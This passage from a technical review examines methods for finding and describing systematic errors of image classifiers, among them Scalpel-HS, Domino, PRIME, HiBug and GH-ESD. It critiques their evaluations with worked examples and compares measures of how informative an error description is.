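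The comparison with Lakkaraju's method is also hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many labels that method could request from people. ResNet made at least 1,115 false positives on Places, so a recall of 0.38 means more than 420 discovered errors. Either the method had more than 300 labels, or the researchers also credited it with errors that nobody had checked. Comparing the human effort would require the number of labels and the extra time that the two Scalpel-HS tasks take.

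Confidence was a weak guide to these errors, but it helped somewhat. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report that checking the least confident predictions did about as well as random choice, though it had a higher F1 in seven of the eight settings. For false negatives with ResNet on Places, its F1 was 0.32, compared with 0.11 for random choice.

### How well it recovered each planted concept

The overall scores combine errors that the method handled very differently. For ResNet, the paper also reports how well Scalpel-HS recovered each planted error:

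| Planted error | Errors on Places | F1 on Places | Errors on MIT67 | F1 on MIT67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten, +person | 488 | 0.71 | 158 | 0.56 |
| Bedroom, +bed | 618 | 0.75 | 545 | 0.47 |
| Conference room, +chair | 9 | 0.13 | 13 | 0 |
| Kitchen, −oven | 45 | 0.44 | 330 | 0.54 |
| Bathroom, −sink | 60 | 0.36 | 90 | 0.57 |
| Dining room, −wine glass | 162 | 0.67 | 166 | 0.44 |
| Living room, −sofa | 98 | 1.00 | 76 | 0.62 |
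| Conference room, −woman at table | 16 | 0.13 | 207 | 0.08 |
| Kindergarten, −boy wearing shirt | 47 | 0.12 | 66 | 0.59 |

The paper counts every row except chairs on MIT67 as a success, which is generous. For women at tables on MIT67, Scalpel-HS found only about 11 of the 207 errors, and five out of six of its flags were wrong. Small numbers may explain the poor scores for chairs, but they cannot explain this result. The two concepts that describe a relation, "woman at table" and "boy wearing shirt", had three of the five lowest scores. Relations were one of the main reasons for using scene graphs, but two examples are too few to tell whether they are generally harder.

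People and beds account for 1,106 of the 1,115 planted false positives on Places, and for 703 of the 716 on MIT67. So, at least for ResNet, the strong results for false positives come almost entirely from two concepts.

The planted errors may also favour the method, because the researchers chose concepts that were frequent in the scene graphs, which Scalpel-HS uses to decide which photographs are similar. If the program that makes the graphs detects a person in two photographs, their vectors will tend to be closer, so failures caused by the presence of people are likely to fall into a few groups. The graphs would not help to group failures caused by something they do not record, such as dim light or an unusual camera angle.

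Natural errors would be a fairer test in this respect. Examples from the paper include (Hospital Room, +sink, Bathroom) and (Conference Room, −chair at table, Kitchen). The researchers report detecting 19% extra false positives and 38% extra false negatives of this kind, but they do not give the totals behind these percentages. Nobody knows the true causes of these errors, so the triples could be plausible but wrong. On their companion page, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues show an incorrect description next to each example, planted or natural, but do not give a rate for such mistakes.

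The method reduces the amount of annotation needed. With 300 annotated photographs, it found more than 60% of the planted errors on Places (roughly 930) and 42% of those on MIT67 (roughly 670). These counts are two to three times the number of annotated photographs. As the number of annotated photographs rose from 50 to 300, recall rose faster than precision fell.

### What the human tasks add

To measure what people contributed, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues ran three versions of the method: one without human tasks, one with REALLY-KNOWS only, and one with both tasks. With 300 annotated photographs, the full version had 26% higher precision and 10% higher recall than the version without human tasks. Its precision and recall were both 5% higher than those of the version with REALLY-KNOWS only.

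The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. REALLY-KNOWS alone raised precision by about 20% and recall by about 5%, so in either case the separate list of requirements supplied about a fifth of the gain in precision and half of the gain in recall. The list helped precision more when the budget was small.

A gain of five percent is modest for a second task that needed another 300 workers. It may understate the value of human requirements, however, because the experiment added a full list to relevance ratings in REALLY-KNOWS that already include some requirements, rather than to a method that has none.

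The extra list should matter most for missing concepts, because a worker who sees only the highlighted objects can report a suspicious chair but has no reason to mention an oven that the map does not highlight. The paper does not give separate results for false positives and false negatives here, nor does it name the network or the photographs. It also reports no margin of error, so a difference of 5% could partly be due to chance.

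People may have helped simply by checking labels. On the companion page, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues list "validating the given label of the scene" as one step of the SHOULD-KNOW task, and REALLY-KNOWS workers also rate relevance to a given label. Anyone who confirms that a photograph shows a kitchen knows that "conference room" is wrong, without having to name a concept such as an oven. To test whether concepts helped, the researchers could have run a fourth version in which people supplied only the correct label for each representative. The method would then have flagged the confident predictions around every representative the classifier had mislabeled. If that version had performed equally well, the concepts would have added nothing to detection.

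The method's automatic parts also mattered. In tests with ResNet on Places, vectors that included the names of objects and relations outperformed purely visual ones at almost every budget. The new partitioning had much higher precision than random sampling, k-means or Lakkaraju's partitioning, with similar recall. Good grouping could therefore explain a considerable part of the method's success.

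### Does a mismatch explain the error?

The triple (Kitchen, −oven, Conference Room) contains a causal claim, but comparing the lists shows only that the oven was required and apparently unused. Connecting this to the error also requires knowing how often the model ignores the oven when it gets the label right.

A concept's absence from the learned list helps to predict an error only if the concept is missing more often for errors than for correct predictions. Suppose 200 photographs of kitchens show an oven, the model mislabels 40 of them, and the oven is missing from the learned list for 36 of those 40. If it is also missing for 144 of the 160 correct predictions, the error rate is 20% whether or not the oven is on the list. If it is missing for only 16 of the correct predictions, the error rate is 69% when the oven is missing and 3% when it is listed. Even then, something else could cause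 both the missing oven and the error.

The annotated photographs presumably included some that the networks had labelled correctly, so the researchers may have had the data for this comparison, but they do not report the comparison.

Later work at the same university suggests that mismatches are common in correct predictions. Nawar (2023), in *A System for Model Diagnosis centered around Human Computation*, compared expected and learned concepts only for correctly labelled photographs. For those from the Scalpel-HS scene data, the model was a widely used one with no planted errors. It appeared to recognise kindergartens by the presence of people and dorm rooms by a pillow. In a few photographs it also seemed to use children as a sign of a hospital room, so the same concept accompanied two different correct labels. For every class, the model also failed to use the most typical expected combination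 of concepts in at least some photographs.

These findings are limited because they depend on saliency maps and because the workers in Nawar's experiments were simulated from stored annotations. Still, if a model can label a dorm room correctly while relying on a pillow, finding "+pillow" in an error does not explain why the model mislabeled that photograph.

Nawar's system also improves the comparison by replacing the single required list with several combinations of concepts for each class, each scored for how typical it is. "Oven and counter" and "fridge and stove" can then both be acceptable ways to recognise a kitchen. The comparison can therefore distinguish a model that has used a different acceptable combination from one that has used none.

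A model can also fail without any mismatch between the required concepts and the learned ones. In the *CB-SLICE* tests, a model recognised both digits in a picture correctly but still gave the wrong sum. Nawar describes a bird classifier that was trained to make certain confusions. It had learned some of the feature combinations that people expected for a duck called the bufflehead, but it still often confused buffleheads with hooded mergansers. The features it used were reasonable but did not separate the two species. Among the eight patterns in *Shared Interest*, "sufficient context" is a correct prediction based on the surroundings, and "confuser" is a wrong prediction based on the features that people marked.

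### When a "missing" concept works in reverse

The planted errors with a minus sign raise a different problem. The researchers removed ovens from the training photographs of kitchens but left them in those of other rooms. Training on these photographs favors treating an oven as evidence *against* a kitchen rather than ignoring it, because every oven in them is in another room.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues come close to this point in a note on a living room example that the model labelled "dorm room". Their triple for it is (Living Room, −sofa, Dorm Room), but they add that the sofa also leads to a false positive for dorm rooms. If so, the model did use the sofa, and (Living Room, +sofa, Dorm Room) would be at least as accurate.

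The remedy depends on whether the model ignores a concept or associates it with the wrong class. If it ignores sofas, engineers might need to make them easier to detect. If it has learned that sofas belong in dorm rooms, it detects them well enough and needs more training images of living rooms with sofas. A saliency map may not distinguish the two cases, since many maps show how strongly a region affects the score but not in which direction.

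Editing a photograph would help show whether the model used an object in it. Suppose the model gives a living room with a sofa a score of 0.2 for "living room". If the score stays at 0.2 when the sofa is painted over, and also when similar areas of wall are, the model probably didn't use the sofa in that photograph. If the score rises to 0.6 only when the sofa is painted over, the sofa counted against the correct label. The same kind of edit, such as removing only the chair, could help to choose among the six triples for the kitchen labelled "conference room".

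The paper does not include such a test, but the researchers write that they are "sure" about the model's rationale for the photographs that people annotated. They generalise more cautiously, acknowledging that the model may not make confident errors on every photograph with the same characteristics.

The doctoral thesis *From Recognition to Understanding* (Sharifi Noorian, 2025) returns to Scalpel-HS without answering these objections. It repeats the original results, including the claim that Scalpel-HS leads on every metric. The limitations it adds concern the people involved: their judgements vary, their work is expensive to scale up, and their biases may enter the system. These are real difficulties, but solving them would not show that a mismatch had caused an error. Nawar openly states the underlying assumption that a model should be more reliable when its features match human expectations.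 That may be true on average, but it would not identify the cause of a particular mistake.

### The wording was not tested

Scalpel-HS finds further errors by looking for similar photographs, so its precision and recall are weak evidence of whether the triples are correct. If someone replaced "oven" with "fridge" in every triple after the groups had been chosen for flagging, the method would still flag the same photographs and its overall scores would not change. The results for individual planted concepts come closer to testing the descriptions, but even there the method extends a concept from one photograph to similar ones without checking that it applies to each.

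In a direct test, people who had not seen the representative photograph would receive the triple and search a new collection for kitchens with a visible oven. The researchers would measure how often the model confidently misclassified these kitchens as conference rooms, then do the same for kitchens without an oven and kitchens with a fridge. If the error rate was highest for kitchens with an oven, the wording would have picked out something that "kitchen" alone does not. Johnson and colleagues used a similar procedure for descriptions of image clusters.

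A system can also use concepts directly to detect errors. Chen (2022) proposes a "rejector" that uses features people help to specify, instead of confidence, to decide when to withhold a model's answer. Replacing "oven" with "fridge" in such a system could change which answers it rejects, so its accuracy would depend on having the right concepts.

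## Descriptions written automatically in plain language

Scalpel-HS depends on workers to name the concepts behind a classifier's errors. Other methods write the descriptions automatically, usually for error slices, which are coherent subsets of the data on which a model does markedly worse than elsewhere. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the members of a slice share a property an expert would recognise. It also requires that the model's accuracy on them be lower than on the rest by some margin, which was ten percentage points in the paper's tests.

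This definition does not depend on confidence. If a classifier is right about 70% of white dogs and 90% of other animals, white dogs are an error slice whether its confidence in the mistakes was 0.55 or 0.99. White dogs are a blind spot only if the mistakes above the confidence threshold are concentrated among them. The methods below do not apply a confidence threshold, so their results are only indirect evidence about unknown unknowns.

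These methods also need labelled data. A slice discovery method starts with a trained classifier and a dataset with correct labels, so it can count every error from the start, whereas Lakkaraju's search had to request each label. Such a method suits an engineer who wants to audit a model on a test set, but not someone who has only unlabelled inputs from a model in use.

The wording often comes from a model such as CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The model is trained on images paired with captions, so an image and a fitting caption have similar embeddings. A computer can therefore compare a group of photographs with thousands of phrases and return the closest phrase.

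Researchers can find a group of errors and then look for words that describe it, or they can assign words to every image and then look for groups with many errors. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls these approaches "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice".

### Clusters first, words second

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, begins by computing an embedding zᵢ for each image. It then sorts the images into overlapping clouds with a mixture model, like the one in *CB-SLICE*. Each cloud Sⱼ has a typical embedding, a typical correct label and a typical predicted label. The fit maximises

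Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

where yᵢ is the correct label, ŷᵢ is the classifier's label, and γ sets how much the labels count compared with the image's content. Suppose that 90% of a cloud's images show dogs and that the classifier labels 80% of the cloud "cat". A dog labelled "cat" then gets a factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a dog labelled "dog" gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With γ = 1, the misclassified dog fits the cloud four times as well as a correctly classified dog with the same embedding. With γ = 2, it fits 16 times as well.

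This makes the groups rich in errors, but it can leave out correctly classified images of the same kind, as Johnson and colleagues suspected.

To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding for the cluster's most common class. For a cluster of white dogs, this should remove most of what dogs have in common and leave something close to "white". It then returns the phrase whose embedding has the highest dot product with the difference.

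Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation that the model could have learned, and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym for 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlation slices and 39% of the slices with wrong labels. These rates are impressive given that Domino chose from thousands of phrases, but they are too low for an engineer to rely on the top phrase alone.

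The evidence that language helps to find slices is mixed. In tests on photographs with simulated predictions, CLIP's embeddings beat those of BiT, a model trained without text, by nine points. With real trained classifiers, there was no difference. For correlation slices in photographs, sorting images by correct and predicted label worked better than Domino's mixture model. Sorting can work well because, if a classifier mistakes empty skies for birds, most of the skies will already be among the pictures it wrongly labels "bird".

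### Failure directions

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) replaces clusters with one linear classifier per class, trained on CLIP embeddings to separate the images that the original model got right from those it got wrong. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the "failure direction", and images further along it should be harder for the model.

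The method scores captions against the same direction. It starts with a generic caption r, such as "a photo of a cat", and a more specific caption c, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". It computes (c − r) / ‖c − r‖, which keeps only what the specific caption adds, and picks the caption for which this vector points furthest towards the errors.

In one test, Jain and colleagues trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, with too few old women and young men in the training data. These groups made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors. In another test, they took 20 classes and made one of the five subclasses in each rare, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The top caption named the rare subclass in 80% of the classes. The method had only the five subclass names to choose from, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.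 This task was easier than the one Domino faced.

The researchers had planted no error for X-rays of patients without fluid around the lungs. The images the method flagged were blurrier and darker, and 60% of them were taken from front to back, compared with 38% of all images in the class. The published shares imply a real but modest difference: the model was wrong on about 18% of front-to-back images and 9% of the others. The method also flagged 28% of the images when only 13% were errors, so more than half of its flags were false alarms. The cause of the errors is uncertain. The usual back-to-front X-ray requires a patient who can stand, so the model may have had trouble with the view, the blur or signs of a more serious illness.

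Ordering the X-rays by the model's confidence picked out the front-to-back images less consistently, so this result is more relevant to unknown unknowns than most of the others. However, the researchers acknowledge that one direction per class finds only the most prominent failure. If a model fails on both white cats and cats in boxes, the direction may point to one of them or somewhere between the two.

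### Tags first, search second

*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) questions whether closeness in CLIP's space reflects shared meaning, using photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. If the space reflected these attributes well, two faces with many attributes in common would seldom be further apart than two random faces. Pairs with at least five attributes in common were further apart 34% of the time, compared with 50% for random pairs. This is evidence against clustering by distance, but weaker evidence against Jain's approach, because images can be far apart overall and still lie on the same side of a line.

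PRIME therefore starts with words. An image-tagging model lists what each photograph shows, which leaves about 100 tags per class after the removal of rare ones. The method then tries every combination of up to four tags. A combination S counts as a failure mode of class c if it meets three conditions:

- At least s images have all the tags.
- The accuracy on those images is at least a points below the accuracy for the whole class.
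- Dropping any tag raises the accuracy by a minimum amount: 10 points for pairs, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four.

The last condition keeps irrelevant words out of the description. On a dataset of 88,400 photographs, with s = 30 and a = 30, the search took under five minutes and found 132 failure modes. One of them was a black ape hanging from a branch. On images that the search had not used, the classifier's accuracy on apes was:

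| Tags present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| black | 73% |
| hang | 70% |
| branch | 69% |
| hang, branch | 56% |
| hang, black | 56% |
| branch, black | 55% |
| hang, branch, black | 41% |

In the original data, accuracy was 86% for all apes and 42% for those with all three tags, so the description held up well on new images. That check is essential for a search this large, because 100 tags allow about four million combinations of up to four tags.

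In *HiBug*, Chen, Li and Xu ask ChatGPT for attributes to describe the data, such as aspects of human appearance for a model that detects lipstick. A vision-language model, BLIP, suggests values for each attribute from representative photographs, such as "blonde" for hair colour, and then assigns a value to every photograph. HiBug groups the photographs by these values and reports the groups with low accuracy. It also distinguishes two likely causes, which are rarity in the training data (a "rare case") and a spurious correlation, which a strong link between an attribute and the model's predictions suggests.

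On 457 test problems with a planted correlation of at least 0.7, HiBug named the exact feature or a synonym in 72.6%, and at least the right attribute in 84.9%. The paper compares this with about 20% for Domino, which it gets by multiplying Domino's 50% precision by its 41% success rate at naming slices. This is unfair to Domino because the 41% was already a share of all the test problems of that kind, including those where Domino missed the slice. HiBug's tests also left out 423 of the 880 problems because their correlations were weaker.

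HiBug2 widens the vocabulary to include the background and the image as a whole, with tags such as "background clutter: high". To find useful attributes, it has a GPT model compare pairs of images, and asks which features could make similar classes hard to tell apart. The method ignores groups of fewer than ten images. Adding a tag can never increase the number of matching images, so once a group is too small, the search can skip every combination that adds tags to it. If only eight photographs show a white bear sitting down, for example, it doesn't count those that also show it indoors. This made the search for combinations of four tags about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

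On photographs of five kinds of bear, the search reported 1,086 slices (combinations of three tags) for one classifier, 499 for another and 384 for a third. These counts overstate the number of separate weaknesses. A photograph with 20 tags belongs to 1,140 combinations of three, so a single weakness can appear under many descriptions. Some slices may also be due to chance. HiBug2 requires a drop of 20 points in accuracy, and a classifier that is right 78% of the time would get five or fewer right in about one in 20 random groups of ten photographs.

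In HiBug2, Chen and colleagues also compared the worst slices of different models. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, but by 31% among the three bear classifiers. The researchers suggest that the detectors struggle with images that are hard for any detector, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data.

### What each order can miss

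Clustering can miss a failure whose examples are scattered across the embedding space. Even when it groups the right images, the phrase retrieved to describe them can be wrong. Candidate captions made from templates may be nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", an example that Chen, Li and Xu cite.

Searching by tags guarantees that the tagger gave all members of a group a common tag, but it cannot describe anything outside the tag vocabulary. PRIME mainly considers tags whose presence lowers accuracy, so it could miss "a kitchen with no visible oven". Eyuboglu and colleagues cite a practical case where absence matters, in which models detect collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them and fail on patients without drains. HiBug can express some absences, such as "beard: no", and *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, describes a method that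 forms candidate slices from images lacking an attribute.

Tags also omit how the things in an image relate to each other. PRIME found that accuracy on foxes fell from 82% to 35% in zoo photographs tagged "white", but the tag doesn't specify whether the fox or something else is white. Similarly, the tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't specify what is hidden or what is hiding it.

A fixed test set limits both orders. A failure that occurs in only five photographs is too small for PRIME or HiBug2 to report, and one that occurs in none can't be found. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this limit by studying image generators, which can produce new examples on request. They searched combinations of 758 things and 437 attributes and found more than 247,000 error slices in one model. Testing a classifier this way would require images from another source,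 and someone would have to know their correct labels.

### Testing written hypotheses

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces tags with full phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The method is for object detection and segmentation, in which a model locates or outlines objects. It examines each object or region separately, because a model may find ten cars in a photograph of a street but miss the one bicycle.

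A language model first suggests conditions that are likely to make the task hard, knowing only what the task is. A vision-language model then describes a sample of regions in the dataset, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. For each hypothesis and region, the vision-language model answers whether the region fits. The method converts the scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

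match = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

With scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match is 0.88.

The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the match increases. It sorts the regions that score above 0.5, fits straight lines to successive small groups, and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. If the error rate rises from 20% at a match of 0.6 to 41% at 0.9, the slope is 0.7 and the hypothesis passes. Using the steepest slope makes it easier for a hypothesis to pass by luck, since one small group is enough. A variant that used rank correlation instead performed about equally well, even with a correction for testing many hypotheses, which suggests that the results do not depend on using the steepest slope.

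To test the method, three researchers studied the errors of several models on about 12,000 images and wrote 42 descriptions, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the detection slices, an average of 73% of the ten best matches for each slice were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2. The phrases were also much more economical:

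| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions produced | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share relevant to a known slice | 74% | 36% |
| Share of known slices found | 90% | 71% |

The lower two rows rely on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that also wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, so those verdicts may be biased towards its own wording. The researchers also replaced all errors outside the known slices with correct answers. This makes scoring cleaner, but real models have other errors that could hide a pattern or suggest a false one.

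Results on standard datasets vary widely between papers. For photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, *GH-ESD* reports perfect precision for Domino on the top ten images, while *CB-SLICE* reports 0.53 on an ordinary network. *CB-SLICE* used validation images drawn from the training set, where the difficult combinations are rare. A method's score therefore depends heavily on how many examples of the failure it has.

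### Using words that doctors wrote

In medicine, many images already come with text. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* extends Domino to chest X-rays by combining embeddings of the image, the radiologist's report and the technical data recorded with the scan. It defines an error attribute as one for which

e(images of class y with the attribute) ≫ e(images of class y without it)

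where e is the error rate.

The framework finds such attributes by comparing the reports in an error slice with those of correctly classified images of the same class. It gives a word more weight in a report if the word is frequent there but rare in other reports. A word's distinctiveness is its average weight in the error slice minus its average weight in the comparison group. If "tube" averages 0.30 in the error slice and 0.10 in the comparison group, its distinctiveness is 0.20.

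The researchers planted three kinds of failure and repeated each experiment 100 times, with 300 test images per run, a fifth of them from the planted failure group. The table shows the average share of the top ten images that came from that group. The baseline is that group's share of all misclassified images.

| Information used | Spurious link with medical devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels on frontal views |
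|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Technical data only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and technical data | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Image and technical data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Baseline, no slices | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The result of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the technical data include whether an X-ray is a side view. When the labels were wrong, half of the combinations tested did no better than the baseline.

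The words were often close to the planted cause. "Tube" and "line" appeared for medical devices, and "lateral" for side views. For mislabeled frontal views, the most distinctive word was "portable". The researchers explain that the word indicates X-rays taken from front to back, which are frontal views. A radiologist might make that connection, but an engineer could conclude that the portable machine was at fault.

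### Asking a person about selected examples

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give part of the work back to people. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answers that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. An algorithm could look for a similar question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go north or south, and ask a person whether the model's wrong answer belongs to the same pattern. Each reply would help the algorithm choose the next example.

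The test used online comments labelled for toxicity. A small classifier used the internal numbers of the language model Llama 3.1 to predict whether a comment belonged to a given slice, and selected the comments it was least sure of for checking. This differs from checking the original model's least certain predictions, because that model may be entirely confident about a comment whose membership of the slice is uncertain.

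For a slice called "disagree", one version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 comments labelled (2%). Another needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because such comments share vocabulary. Some slices based on readers' reactions, such as "sad", barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

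These figures show how easily a computer can learn to apply a category that people have already defined. They do not show that a model fails unusually often on comments that people disagree about, because the experiment measured slice membership rather than error rates. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without the size of the slice, since always answering "no" would score well on a small slice.

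### Do the words explain the classifier's errors?

*CB-SLICE* argues that most of these descriptions come from auxiliary models with no connection to the classifier's reasoning, so the descriptions may be inaccurate or reflect the auxiliary models' biases. In one example, a classifier mistook a group of women for men. Bias-to-Text, a captioning method, produced the word "native" for this group, and Domino's retrieval step produced "man". "Man" may just repeat the classifier's wrong answer, and it doesn't indicate which women the classifier gets wrong.

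An outside model's representations can be better for grouping a classifier's errors than the classifier's own, even though they contain no information about how the classifier made those errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that both CLIP and BiT outperformed the trained classifier's internal representations by nearly 15 points on photographs, although CLIP's advantage was much smaller for correlation slices. Jain and colleagues avoided the classifier's own representations because a network that has memorised a few images of old women in its training data may represent new ones quite differently.

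Some descriptions use no information about the classifier. In one HiBug2 experiment, a GPT model predicted difficult combinations of tags from only the task and the vocabulary. The bear classifier's performance was 18.4% lower on these than overall, compared with 7.6% lower on combinations made by changing one tag in a known error slice. GH-ESD's hypotheses based only on general knowledge reached a precision of 0.62, while those drawn from the dataset reached 0.21. The language models could apparently predict what makes images hard to recognise. Such predictions are useful for choosing what to test, but they are not evidence of what a particular classifier has learned.

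A description can predict errors without naming their cause, as Bansal and colleagues said of their specification sheets. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns against explanations that redescribe a model's behaviour in ways that could not be proved wrong. A slice description can be proved wrong, because anyone can collect new photographs that fit it and count the classifier's errors. PRIME's descriptions passed this kind of test.

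The reply is sound for prediction, with one qualification. PRIME measured the error rate on photographs that its tagging model labelled "black", "hang" and "branch", but a user would judge by eye whether those words apply. Chen and colleagues argue in *HiBug2* that a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average, which holds if the mistakes are random. But if the tagger and the classifier both make more mistakes on dark photographs, a wrong tag could predict errors well and still mislead anyone who took it literally, much like the nonexistent cats reported by the captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied.

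Prediction is also less reliable when circumstances change. "Portable" may predict errors on frontal X-rays in a hospital that takes most of them with portable machines, but it would miss many of those errors in a hospital that uses fixed machines. Someone who wanted to rely on the word in the second hospital would need to know why it had worked in the first.

### The missing requirements

Scalpel-HS collected requirements from workers, but none of these methods involves asking people what the classifier should know. They instead use the correct labels to define what counts as an error and the vocabulary to define what can appear in a description.

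Annotators' labels are sometimes a poor substitute for the correct answers. If annotators labelled every kitchen without an oven "dining room" and the classifier learned to do the same, its predictions would match the labels and the method would find no error slice. If the annotators were wrong and the classifier right, the method could report a slice of errors that the classifier had not made.

These vocabularies do not separate what a model may use from what it should ignore, and neither do the concept lists that language models write for bottleneck models. HiBug comes closest when it reports spurious correlations, such as one between lipstick and gender, but it reports these because they are strong. A person still has to decide that gender is not an acceptable reason for the label.

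A method that describes slices of errors can't reveal a flaw that causes no errors in the test set. Suppose every canoe in the set is on water, nothing else is, and the classifier recognises canoes by the water alone. Its accuracy is perfect, so there is no slice to find. Someone who had listed hull shape as a required concept would have a reason to test the classifier on a canoe in a garage.

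## When a description is informative

A description can be accurate and still be of little use. Suppose a classifier that labels photographs of rooms is wrong slightly more often when a table is visible. "Photographs with a table" is then a correct description, but few people would do anything differently after reading it. Researchers who call a description "informative" may mean any of five things:

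| Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|
| It predicts errors | Compare error rates where it holds and where it does not, on new inputs |
| It separates inputs from one another | Count how many inputs share the same combination of concepts |
| It names the cause | Change the concept in an image and see whether the prediction changes |
| It is unexpected | Ask people beforehand where they think the model fails |
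| It lets people foresee failures | Have people read it, then judge which new inputs the model will get wrong |

A description can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a description might pick out photographs that the classifier labels "conference room" although they show a sink. Most of them are probably kitchens, so the description predicts errors. But it would surprise nobody, and the chairs may have caused the errors rather than the sink. Conversely, an engineer might discover by editing photographs that the model recognises conference rooms by their ceiling lights. That cause would be unexpected, but it would hardly help anyone predict errors if nearly every room in the collection has ceiling lights.

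Published measures of informativeness differ. The score in *CB-SLICE* rewards compact clusters of errors that share a wrong label. In the HiBug2 user study, Chen and colleagues had people rate slices partly on whether the tags matched the failures they expected, which is nearly the opposite of rating surprise. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) measures three outcomes separately: how accurately people predict bicycle demand with a model's help, how well they understand the model, and whether they can pick, from six options, the range of values where it errs badly.

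### Measuring how well a description predicts errors

Suppose the room classifier makes 1,000 confident predictions and 60 of them are wrong. Description A, "labelled 'conference room' but shows a sink", fits 50 photographs, 30 of which are misclassified. Description B, "shows a table", fits 400 photographs, 36 of which are misclassified.

B covers 60% of the errors, and A covers 50%. But the error rate is 9% where B holds and 4% where it does not, so an error is still unlikely when a photograph shows a table. A is more informative because the error rate is 60% where it holds and 3.2% where it does not.

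Mutual information expresses this difference as one number. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about whether a prediction is wrong, once someone knows whether the description holds. For an error rate p, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. If a description holds for a share s of the inputs, its mutual information with the errors is

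I = H(p) − [s · H(p inside) + (1 − s) · H(p outside)]

Before anyone knows about sinks or tables, the uncertainty is H(0.06) = 0.327 bits. The rest follows from the error rates:

- For A, the remaining uncertainty is 0.05 × H(0.6) + 0.95 × H(0.0316) = 0.05 × 0.971 + 0.95 × 0.202 = 0.241 bits. The reduction is about 0.087 bits.
- For B, it is 0.4 × H(0.09) + 0.6 × H(0.04) = 0.4 × 0.436 + 0.6 × 0.242 = 0.320 bits. The reduction is about 0.007 bits.

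A therefore removes about a quarter of the uncertainty and B about 2%. A third description, C, holds for only five photographs, all of them mislabelled:

| Description | Photographs | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 60% | 50% | 0.087 bits |
| B | 400 | 36 | 9% | 60% | 0.007 bits |
| C | 5 | 5 | 100% | 8% | 0.021 bits |

C has the highest error rate and B has the widest coverage, but A is the most informative in this sense because it does reasonably well on both.

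Mutual information does not depend on whether the errors lie inside or outside the description. A description of 500 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly would carry 0.063 bits, although it describes where the model succeeds. The measure also counts all errors equally, so an engineer who fears one rare mistake most might still prefer C.

### Too broad or too narrow

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) measure the two qualities separately in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. Coverage is the share of all errors that fall under a description, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers under it divided by the number of right ones. A has an error ratio of 30/20, or 1.5, and B has one of 36/364, or about 0.1. They considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three.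 They add that a doctor might want a warning even at 0.33, or one time in four.

They applied this threshold to language models answering school mathematics problems and questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. For GPT-4o, one type of school problem passed and accounted for 11.2% of the errors. For the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, five types passed and accounted for 37.6%. On the mathematics part of MMLU, every subject passed for GPT-3.5-turbo. The description "Do not use the model for mathematics" would cover every error in that part of the exam, but it would not show which of those questions the model gets wrong.

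A description can also be too narrow. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that fails on all zebras. "Zebras with people" picks out only images from the blind spot, but a reader might conclude that the model can recognise zebras without people. The researchers accept the narrow description if the method also reports "zebras without people", because a user can combine the two.

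Several good descriptions may be barely more informative than one if they cover mostly the same examples. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) lists married people (14,065), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406) among the worst slices of a census dataset. Husbands and wives together make up nearly all the married people, so someone who has read the first description learns little from the other two.

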